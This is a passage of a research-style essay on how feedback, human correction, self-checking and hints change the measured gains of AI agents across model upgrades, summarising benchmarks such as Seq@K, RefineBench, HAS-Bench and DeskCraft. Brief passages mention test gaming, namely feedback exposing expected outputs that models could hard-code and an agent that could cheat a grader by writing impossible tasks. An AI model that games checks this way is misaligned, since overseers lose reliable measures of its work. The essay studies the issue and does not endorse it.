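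### What people catch, miss and cannot undo

The interactive formula also has a weakness, because it treats c as fixed. c is the share of errors that the person notices and the model then repairs, so it depends on the information in the correction and probably changes when the model does. Nobody seems to have published a measured catch rate for people supervising agents, so the 80% is only an illustration.

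Agents repair some errors themselves, and an improvement in this ability can show up only in autonomous runs. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of error at each of 100 steps, and any uncorrected error fails the task. The older model never recovers, while the newer one repairs three quarters of its errors, such as those that make a test fail. Autonomous success rises from 13% to 61%. If a person catches 80% of errors, including all those the newer model would repair itself, success in interactive use is 67% with either model.

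Recovery is harder when one error leads to another. *Beyond pass@1* attributes steep declines to agents that persist in a wrong hypothesis. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that earlier errors raised the later error rates of models that answer without reasoning first, while Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. In non-reasoning models, a correction at step 5 may prevent several later errors, so the formula understates its benefit. Upgrading to a reasoning model would shrink that extra benefit.

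People also miss errors, and may miss a larger share of them as models improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers found that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step, but the remaining errors are subtler, so the person catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The rate of uncaught errors stays at 0.2% per step. Over 100 steps, interactive success stays at 82%, while autonomous success rises from 37% to 61%.

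A corrector can also break steps that were right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that this happens when users prompt models to reconsider their answers, and the users who stepped in too early in HAS-Bench did something similar. Suppose a person catches 80% of the errors but spoils one in 500 correct steps. On a 100-step task, the person raises the success rate from 37% to 67% for a model that errs on 1% of steps, but lowers it from 90% to 80% for a model that errs on 0.1%. Once correction does more harm than good, the better model should get less supervision, and a team that keeps supervising it as before will measure a smaller gain than the model could deliver.

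Some errors can't be repaired by the time anyone sees them, such as deleting a file with no backup or emailing the wrong customer. If one error in ten is like this and the model errs on 1% of steps, a reviewer who spots every mistake afterwards still can't raise the success rate on a 100-step task above about 90%. METR's data provide little evidence about this case because very few of its tasks are "punishing". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this limitation from METR's own list. A person can prevent these errors by approving risky actions before the agent takes them, as the customer did in the airline task. But the person then has to judge the action without seeing its result, which probably makes errors harder to catch.

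## How much the feedback tells the model, and whether the model can use it

The catch rate c in the formula for interactive use depends partly on what each correction contains. A developer who types "you dropped the user ID in the second call" gives the model more information than a test suite that prints "failed", and some models can make better use of either message than others.

Feedback bandwidth is the amount of usable information a model receives about its errors in each round of feedback. It is often high in interactive use and low in autonomous runs, but a person can type only "still broken", and a scaffold can return a full error report.

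### Bandwidth in bits

Information theory puts numbers on this. A message that had probability p of arriving carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an unlikely message carries more than an expected one. A pass/fail verdict carries one bit on average if passing and failing are equally likely, and less otherwise. If success has a 10% chance, the average is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits

The average of 0.47 bits overstates how much information the model can use. A pass carries 3.32 bits, but it ends the run. The model can act only on a fail, which carries 0.15 bits because failure was likely anyway. If the model had a 90% chance of success, a fail would carry 3.32 bits. A fail is therefore more informative to a stronger model, provided that the model has a reasonable idea of its chances.

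Suppose an attempt has 40 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Feedback that names the faulty step carries log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. A written critique can also say how to repair the step. If each step has eight equally plausible repairs, there are 320 possibilities, and a critique that identifies the right one carries about 8.3 bits. A model that tries the possibilities one at a time needs about 160 attempts on average if it gets only pass or fail, four or five if it is told which step is wrong, and one if it has the critique.

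These counts are upper limits. A model that had already narrowed the fault down to two steps gains one bit from being told which one it was, and an error trace is no help to a model that can't interpret it.

### From compiler errors to expert advice

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems with up to ten turns of feedback. They sort feedback by whether it locates the fault and whether it guides the repair. A compiler locates only syntax and type errors. A complete set of tests locates the fault but gives no advice about fixing it. A simulated expert does both, because GPT-4o compares the model's code with a correct solution and describes the changes needed. The models are old, so their scores are history, but the gap between a weak and a strong one is still instructive:

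| Feedback | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 46.0% | 10.8 points |
| Compiler errors | 35.2% | 46.0% | 10.8 points |
| Compiler errors and full test results | 37.5% | 70.5% | 33.0 points |
| Compiler errors and expert advice | 82.8% | 89.7% | 6.9 points |

Compiler errors made no difference, most likely because the code already compiled. Test results helped GPT-4 a lot but barely helped the smaller model, since the model still has to work out the fix after a test fails. When expert advice also included the fix, the smaller model nearly caught up with GPT-4.

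Part of that catching up is a ceiling effect. GPT-4's odds of solving a problem were 1.6 times the smaller model's without feedback, 4 times with test results and 1.8 times with expert advice. Measured in odds, the gap with expert advice was about the same as without feedback, while the gap with test results grew much too large for the choice of scale to explain. The simulated expert also had the correct solution, which a human reviewer usually doesn't. Han and colleagues checked that its advice didn't leak the solution's code.

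The gap between two models can be largest when the feedback carries a moderate amount of information, because the better model then makes more use of the same message. Both models fail to repair their errors when they get too little information and succeed when they get enough.

### Pass@K and Seq@K

Most benchmarks that allow several attempts ignore feedback. They report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. If p is the chance that one attempt solves a given task, then

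Pass@K = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^K

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, propose a companion measure for attempts made in sequence. After each failure the model receives feedback, and its next prompt contains the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If q₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, q₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on, then

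Seq@K = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K)

The first attempt is the same in both cases, so q₁ equals p, and any benefit from feedback appears in the later terms. If p is 10%, five independent attempts solve the task 41% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 30% on each later attempt, five attempts in sequence solve it 78% of the time.

A Seq@K score means little unless it comes with a description of the feedback. Yen and colleagues used three kinds:

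- Binary feedback, which says only that the attempt failed.
- Raw verifier output, such as the failed tests or the verdict on each item of the rubric (the written list of grading criteria).
- A critique from a language model, which may or may not have access to the rubric.

They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python problems, four models made up to five attempts at 40 tasks, and Yen and colleagues averaged three runs:

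| Model | Independent attempts (Pass@5) | Binary feedback (Seq@5) | Failed tests shown (Seq@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| Gap between best and worst | 10.8 points | 29.2 points | 51.7 points |

A team that replaced Qwen3 Coder Flash with Gemini 3 Flash would lose 7.5 points if its scaffold only retried, but gain 43.4 points if its scaffold returned the failed tests. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the widening of the gap (12.5 to 52.5 points) excludes zero. The feedback also revealed part of the grading by showing the expected output of up to two failed tests, though the prompt told the models not to hard-code those cases.

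AdvancedIF, which tests whether a model follows complicated instructions, gave the opposite result. The gap between the best and worst of seven models was 33.3 points with independent attempts, but 6.7 points when each model got the verdict on every rubric item. Sonnet 4.6 went from last place to a tie for first. The gap shrank mostly because scores were near the ceiling, with every model solving at least 93% of the 30 tasks when given that much feedback. Anyone using such a loop could still conclude that the cheapest of the seven is good enough.

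Choosing a model by the wrong measure can mean solving fewer tasks. Yen and colleagues simulated teams that tried the four coding models on ten tasks, picked one, and ran it with feedback on new tasks. On HumanEval Pro, models picked by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks, while models picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. The Seq@3 trials also cost about a fifth less.

### When "failed" is enough

On HumanEval Pro, Sonnet 4.6 gained 26 points over independent attempts when it was told only that its code had failed. It gained 17 points on MBPP Pro, a similar benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why the code failed. A model with that ability can repair its code from very little feedback, because the problem statement already contains the rest of the information it needs.

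Binary feedback barely helped on CLBench DKR, a benchmark of reasoning with specialised knowledge in which an answer must meet every criterion of a rubric. With this feedback, six models' Seq@5 scores, the kind reported for Sonnet, averaged only 1 point higher than their Pass@5 scores. A programmer can find a bug by rereading the specification, but rereading a question won't reveal a criterion it never mentions.

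Longer feedback isn't necessarily better either. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that a first answer failed and measured what share of them the best later answer met. The share was 36.5% for independent attempts, 34.4% with binary feedback, 36.8% with critiques from a model that didn't have the rubric, and 73.8% with critiques from a model that did. The critic without the rubric wrote whole paragraphs, but they helped only about as much as a fresh attempt. Feedback from a human reviewer who doesn't know what the result is for may help just as little.

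Some models also don't use feedback that would help them. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and the user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback said the model should have declined. GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

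Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks. The revising model acted on none of the feedback in 22% of them, some of it in 34% and all of it in 44%. Revisions that acted on all of it still often failed because fixing one requirement broke another that had been met, the same damage a person can do by correcting steps that were right. GPT-5.2's review of a podcast script went from four failed criteria to one over five attempts, but it had met that last criterion on the previous attempt.

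Yen and colleagues conclude that using feedback is a separate ability from succeeding on a retry. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the correlation between the gain from extra independent attempts and the gain from feedback was −0.08. But the confidence interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and 11 of the 26 pairings gained nothing from extra attempts, which leaves little variation to measure a correlation with. The changes in rank on HumanEval Pro are better evidence for the conclusion.

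### Upgrades with and without a progress signal

Those comparisons are between rival models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, allow a comparison of older and newer models from the same company. Their agents receive the source code of a real program and must find an input that makes it execute one particular branch. In one mode the agent has no means of checking its input. In the other, a tool reports roughly how close the input came. The 60 targets are the same in both, and no person takes part. In Claude Code the pass rates were:

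| Upgrade | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.2 | 1.7% → 26.7% (+25.0) | 23.3% → 41.7% (+18.4) |
| Kimi-K2.6 → Kimi-K3 | 8.3% → 25.0% (+16.7) | 35.0% → 35.0% (0) |
| Qwen3.7-Max → Qwen3.8-Max | 15.0% → 50.0% (+35.0) | 30.0% → 55.0% (+25.0) |

All three upgrades brought a smaller gain when the agent had the signal. The newer models were presumably better at working out from the source code what an input had to look like, and the signal gave the older models another way to find out. Each model had only one run per task, so the exact tie between the two Kimi models is partly luck. Across all seven models that Shi and colleagues ran this way, the average was 19.3% without the signal and 36.4% with it, though the same signal helped much less in some other scaffolds.

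Both columns show autonomous runs, so a team that improved its feedback could see a gain shrink or vanish even if the model stayed the same and no person joined the loop.

### Perfect feedback and imperfect repairs

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave every model complete and correct feedback to remove bandwidth as a factor. The models write text under simple constraints, such as reaching an exact length while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, a program lists every remaining violation, including how many words to add or cut, and the model gets up to eight revisions.

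Mean success over three families of constraints ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Model size explained only part of the range. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B and 72.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Better first drafts didn't explain the 8B model's lead either. When Jiang and colleagues gave it and another model the same draft to revise, it succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often.

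To see what the weaker models were doing, Jiang and colleagues held a draft fixed and varied the requested change in length. Each model responded in its own way. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when the feedback asked for between 10 words fewer and 20 words more. Qwen3 32B could cut more than requested and add less than requested. Most failed runs also became repetitive, and in 79% to 90% of them, depending on the type of constraint, the model produced an exact copy of an earlier draft.

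Deleting the earlier drafts from the prompt made the next draft more likely to differ from all the earlier ones, by 42 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points in GLM-4 9B, but raised final success by only 10.8 and 5.0 points.

The strongest models of 2026 have almost no trouble with these tasks. But counting words is much easier than fixing a program, and the feedback in this experiment gives the required change explicitly. Feedback that contains the answer only implicitly is harder to use.

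### Robots that fail late

A robot's failures are often like that. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for a simulated robot arm. The tasks include hanging up a tool, packing syringes into a container and plugging in a USB-C connector. After each run in the simulator, the agent receives a report and edits its code, with no feedback from a person.

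In one experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how finely the report divided up a run. The agent's first programs succeeded 3% of the time. The success rates after feedback, on arrangements of objects that the agent hadn't practised on, were:

| Feedback | Five tasks together | Tool hanging | Syringe packing | Gear meshing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result per episode | 25% | 7% | 90% | 10% |
| One result per motion | 36% | 45% | 55% | 80% |
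| One result per skill | 52% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A skill here is a meaningful step in the program, such as estimating an object's position or grasping it. In tool hanging, the arm missed the tool at the end of its reach, so an agent that knew only the final result kept rewriting the reaching code. The mistake was earlier, in the program's estimate of the position of the ring on the wrench. Reports for each motion left that estimate out, because estimating a position isn't a motion. Reports for each skill included it, and success reached 90%.

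Per-motion reports divide the run most finely but came second overall. In syringe packing, the coarsest report was best by a wide margin. A syringe lying across the container's opening already shows what went wrong, and the extra detail may have distracted the agent from it. A report's usefulness depends on whether it covers the decision that caused the failure.

A second experiment shows that feedback can become more useful without containing more information. Chen and colleagues described the same scene in several ways. Success was 19% when the description gave only the outcome, and 30% when it gave the positions of everything in room coordinates. Giving the same positions relative to each object raised success to 40%, although these can be calculated from the room coordinates. Labelling the parts of objects that matter for the task raised it to 52%. Converting the coordinates removed a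 calculation that the agent often got wrong. A person who says "you're gripping it too far to the left" does the same conversion without thinking about it.

### Writing a program and repairing one

Chen and colleagues also held the feedback fixed and changed the model. Each model started with a library that included skills written by human experts, wrote a program, and revised it after each of two rounds of feedback. A human-written program succeeded 82% of the time. These are six of the models:

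| Model | First program | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 64% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% |

The first four models started within two points of each other and finished between 46% and 74%. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a plausible first program and repairing it from evidence are different abilities. A benchmark that scores only the first program would show almost no difference between these four models.

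Opus 5.5 scores 22 points higher than Opus 5 on the first program, but only 3 points higher after two rounds of feedback. The newer model gets much right on the first try that the older one has to learn from its mistakes. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol starts 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra but finishes 5 ahead.

The models may also have started at similar levels because they all had the same library of expert skills to build on. Models that mostly assemble ready-made skills will produce much the same first program. Chen and colleagues traced the source of each line and found that 24% of Opus 5's first program was new code for the task, against 4% to 7% for Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The library may have hidden differences in coding ability that would have appeared without it. Chance also plays a part. Opus 5 at three settings of reasoning effort started at 41%, 45% and 57% and finished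 at 81%, 74% and 74%, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 after feedback is much too large to be due to chance.

This ability to repair is probably what a person notices in the third or fourth turn of a conversation. A scaffold that submits the model's first program never uses it, so an upgrade that mainly improves repair will produce little or no gain there.

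### Four levels of feedback on firmware

García-Carrasco and colleagues varied the feedback for a single set of tasks from nothing to a full report, which makes it possible to see how much each addition is worth. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, gave seven models plain-text descriptions of five controllers, such as one that fills and drains a tank. The agents wrote firmware for a simulated microcontroller, and hidden tests decided whether it behaved correctly. The models ran in one scaffold, three times on each task at each level. The table gives passes out of 15 for four of them and the total for all seven:

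| Feedback | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 9B | All seven (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one submission, no testing tools supplied | 13 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| The agent's own tests, then one submission | 14 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass or fail after each submission | 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| A detailed failure report after each submission | 14 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 56 |

GPT-5.4 was near the top at every level of feedback and had almost nothing to gain from it. The weaker models had more to gain, and the detailed report helped them most. Upgrading from Qwen3.5 35B-A3B to GPT-5.4 would bring ten more passes for a team whose agents test their own work, but only four more for a team that returns detailed reports.

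Some of the improvement at the last two levels may come from extra attempts rather than extra information, because agents could submit more than once only at those levels. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per cell, a difference must be roughly 45 to 50 percentage points to be reliable, so only the broad pattern deserves much trust.

The self-testing tools added only two passes in 105. An agent's own tests can easily miss the requirement that its code gets wrong. The tank controller must switch the pump on when the level is below 30 and off when it is above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that an agent may test the two thresholds but not the range between them. All its tests then pass, and it submits a faulty controller.

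### Checking its own work

Many autonomous runs have no verifier. Nobody has written tests for a market report or a legal memo, so the only feedback comes from the model itself. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The scaffold only asks the model to review and improve its answer.

Early work disagreed about whether models improve their answers by critiquing them. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), methods such as Self-Refine (2023) reported gains. A 2023 paper by Huang and others then found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning problems this way. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and others argued that the literature often overstated the benefit through impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. Some experiments had used the correct answer to guide the revision. A scaffold that asks for a revision only when the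 answer is wrong gives the model outside information about whether it was right, and also prevents it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) contains another false gain. A second pass raised the accuracy of one model, Hy3, by 27.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The grading program could read both answers on about half the questions, and the second pass changed none of those answers. The whole gain came from answers that had been unreadable the first time, for example because the model reached its length limit before stating a choice. A team that measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had found its own mistakes.

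Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, separated the ability to find a mistake from the ability to fix it. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten items. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, and GPT-4.1 does the grading. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns each, with different amounts of guidance. For two of the models the pass rates were:

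| Guidance | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Revision with no guidance | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Revision with the full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Revision with the list of failed items | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Neither model improved much on its own. Both improved greatly once they had the checklist, even though nobody had told them which items they had failed. They could therefore make most of the repairs but hadn't known what to look for. When Lee and colleagues gave models half of the items, the models fixed those and mostly left the others.

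The models also stopped too early. In the runs without guidance, each model could decide when its answer was finished. Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn on average, with fewer than a third of their answers passing. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first turn, and in the example Lee and colleagues print, the model confirms its earlier answer instead of looking for another approach.

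Guidance changed how some models ranked. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 8.3 points when both revised alone, but trailed by 19.4 points (79.0% to 98.4%) when both had the list of failed items. Lee and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 10,000 tokens and ran GPT-5 at medium effort, which may have lowered its scores. The checklist items are also the grading criteria, so the guided scores reflect feedback from a reviewer who knows exactly how the work will be judged, and few people give feedback that exact.

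These were the leading models of late 2025. In June 2026, Stav and colleagues reported results more favourable to self-correction, but mainly on one kind of task. They tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, on puzzles that ask for true and false values satisfying a long logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one is routine. A second pass raised Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and it turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. The model gets no outside information in the second pass, but it can now check whether its answer satisfies the formula.

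Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They had language models rate how easy each type of task's answers were to check, and the gain from a second pass rose with that rating (a rank correlation of 0.65). On tasks such as recommending films, where answers were hard to check and needed little reasoning, a second pass either didn't help or made results worse. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

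Self-correction therefore tends to shrink a stronger model's lead when the weaker model can check its own answers. On the logic puzzles, the gap between Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 62 points to 35, partly because Gemini 3 Pro had only three points left to gain. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises another reason from Li (2026). Weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, because the errors that remain in a strong model are more fundamental.

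Training can improve the skill directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. Such a gain may appear only in autonomous runs, as in the earlier example of a model that repairs its own errors.

When the answer is hard to check, a model that revises is about as likely to do harm as good. Stav and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. When the model revised its answers, it changed 10.6% of them from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. If a verifier had given the model one reliable bit of feedback per answer, indicating whether it was right, and the model had left the right answers alone, accuracy would have reached 44.7%, about nine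 points higher than without the verifier.

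## What a person adds besides feedback: missing requirements, hints and choices

A program can supply much of the feedback a model needs, but people also give it things that an error report doesn't contain. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a crash. Halfway through, she mentions that the fix has to work with an old version of the database, a detail missing from the bug report. Later she suggests checking the cache. When the agent offers two patches, she picks the shorter one and rewrites its last function herself.

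Besides feedback, a person can supply a missing requirement, give a hint, choose among outputs or take over a step. HAS-Bench's rescue rates combine all four kinds of help, but they are worth separating because each changes the measured gain from a model upgrade differently. People also disagree about whether a success that depended on such help shows what the model can do.

### Clever Hans and the question of credit

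Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst, whose book on the case appeared in English in 1911, found that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by the questioner. Hans couldn't give the right answer when the questioner didn't know it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applied the story to language models in a column for Communications of the ACM, written when GPT-4 was new. His team had tested models on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block puzzles, and its performance collapsed when the team disguised the names of the objects and actions. Other researchers reported much better results by prompting a model repeatedly. Kambhampati argued that the model only produces guesses, and a person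 who knows the right answer steers it there, perhaps without meaning to. In his view, both the credit and the blame for any accuracy then belong "squarely to the human in the loop".

He suggested checking whether a person or a program does the prompting, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to think harder. He preferred an external verifier for both prompting and certifying. His wider conclusion, that language models can't really plan, is long out of date, but the argument about credit doesn't depend on it. Any model might fail alone and succeed with help from someone who knows the answer.

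The opposing view is that using help well is an ability of the model. The four models that got the same kind of test results on HumanEval Pro improved by very different amounts, and most of that difference has to come from the models.

Part of the disagreement is about what the score should measure. A score that a model gets with human help misleads only people who think the model got it alone. The horse Clever Hans had a rare skill at reading people, but his audience thought he was doing arithmetic.

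The Clever Hans objection also gets stronger the more the helper has to know. Stating a missing requirement takes the least knowledge, because people only need to know what they want. Giving a good hint takes some knowledge of the solution, choosing well takes the ability to recognise one, and taking over a step takes the most, because the helper must be able to do the work.

### Requirements the task left out

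Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how ambiguous or missing information affects agents. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, and six more versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four scaffolds. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that met the constraints by 73.0 points.

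Ordinary users leave things out too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine models 74 tasks in a web browser. The agent got either the original instruction or a request rephrased by a simulated user, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, who also answered the agent's questions. With simulated users, the share of requirements met fell from 68.9% to 44.1%. Omissions explain only part of the drop, because in 59.9% of the cases that lost points the agent had acted on what the user asked for and got it wrong.

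The change in wording changed how the models ranked. With the original instructions, Kimi K3 met 76.8% of requirements and Grok 4.6 met 68.4%. Averaged over the simulated users, Grok was ahead by one point.

Crediting the model seems right when a person only supplies information the task left out. A customer who says "economy, please" hasn't helped find the flight, and even a very intelligent agent couldn't know that preference for certain without being told. Nor can the agent be picking up the solution from the customer's cues, as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners, because the customer doesn't know the solution either. A fair objection is that the score then describes the model plus a person who answers questions, so it doesn't predict how the model would handle a vague request when nobody is there to answer.

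A model can contribute more to the result by asking for what is missing, but current agents are poor at this. Only 24% of the 609 questions that agents asked in PersonaCUABench were about a requirement the user had omitted. Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question, but this didn't recover the loss.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in desktop software such as video editors and 3D modelling programs. In its 152 interactive tasks, a simulated user sends a scripted message after a set number of steps, when the agent declares it has finished, or when the agent asks. Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 both did best when the user gave an explicit correction. They did worse when the user interrupted a job in progress, and worst when they had to ask for missing information, because the models usually went ahead with their first guess instead of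 asking.

DeskCraft also has 386 standard tasks, with every instruction given at the start, and it includes two generations of one model:

| | Interactive tasks | Standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (Kimi-K2.5) | 24.0% | 20.3% |
| Newer model (Kimi-K2.6) | 25.7% | 33.8% |
| Gain | +1.7 points | +13.5 points |

The interaction effect is −11.8 points. This comparison is less clean than the earlier four-cell tables because its two columns contain different tasks. Kimi-K2.5 also simulated the user, which may have suited the older agent. Still, the upgrade considerably improved performance on tasks with complete instructions and barely changed it on tasks where the user's messages arrived along the way.

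A model can learn to ask good questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to question a simulated user before the programming starts. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. But Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked questions varied more between scaffolds than between models, so a well-timed question is partly due to the scaffold's design.

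Huang and colleagues estimated that answering each question the agents asked would have helped mostly with unfinished work. Most of the broken constraints would have stayed broken, presumably because an agent that hasn't heard of a rule has little reason to ask about it.

Sometimes the user adds a requirement that the grading program doesn't check. In one PersonaCUABench task, the user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it. The grading program recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave the agent 5 out of 5. Stops of this kind made up 11.2% of the cases that lost points. A model that got better at respecting such requests would get a lower score from the grading program.

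### Hints at the solution

A hint contains part of the answer, so the objection is stronger here. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, had ten people with Minecraft experience advise an agent that plays the game. The agent tended to fail because it lacked simple knowledge, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe or that digging down is the best way to find stone. It completed 10% of the hard tasks alone, and 68% when it showed a player its log each time it got stuck and used the advice as given.

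Wang and colleagues then added a language model trained to question the player and turn the answers into a plan. Success rose to 82%, and the player's time per task fell from 310 seconds to 79. They had trained this model on general question-answering data, which taught it how to use an expert but nothing about Minecraft.

Roughly 58 points came from the players' knowledge and 14 from skill in drawing it out and applying it, so both views of credit are partly right. A larger version of the questioning model did slightly better than a smaller one (82% against 78%) and took about a third less of the player's time. Some of that skill therefore seems to improve with a larger model.

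The agent got those hints when it was stuck. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test of advice given beforehand. The game is Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, in which a player can achieve 21 objectives. Epoch gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a guide with all the strategic and tactical advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and stayed far below the expert's 20.

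The agents' main weakness was tactical. In this game, damage uses up the player's cards, which shortens the day. A random player takes 3.5 points of damage per round and an expert takes 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 without the guide. A player can know that avoiding damage matters and still misjudge which threat to deal with this round, and a guide written in advance can't be specific to the cards on the table.

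Epoch AI's test fits the idea that advice given in advance can't replace guidance during the work, but doesn't establish it, because Epoch didn't try giving advice during play. The guide has also produced a larger improvement since late July 2026, when it began recommending a specific deck and listing the steps to follow, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch calls this version an "answer sheet". A high score with it would mostly show that the model can follow instructions.

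Models have also become much better at the game without a guide. GPT-6 Astra plays better than the average person in Epoch's tests. Its jump came partly from exploiting one very powerful card, which earlier models had used less effectively. The best human player had found the same trick, and Epoch has since banned the card. If someone had explained the trick to the older models, Astra's lead might have been much smaller.

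Hints can also widen the gap between models. *ProSoftArena* reports that short cards with molecular formulas and structural facts helped every model use ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but helped Claude most and Qwen2.5-VL little. Qwen's main difficulty was operating the software, and chemistry notes don't help with that.

An experiment in Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares advice at several levels of detail. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 creates benchmarks for AI research agents. It writes ten tasks, other models try to solve them, and the agent revises the tasks over ten rounds. The aim is a harder benchmark, so a lower solver score is better. Since the agent could cheat by writing impossible tasks, its own reference solution has to pass the grader, and a language model judges each version for correctness, feasibility and usefulness,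 among other things.

These are the solver scores, out of 100, for a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve the criticisms of peer reviewers:

| Human direction before the run | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction helped a little or not at all, depending on the solver. Detailed direction roughly halved the scores of Muse Spark and Nemotron, and the agent never saw Nemotron's results. The comparison with no direction is loose, because that row is a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. A person also picked out source material for the detailed condition, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the sources.

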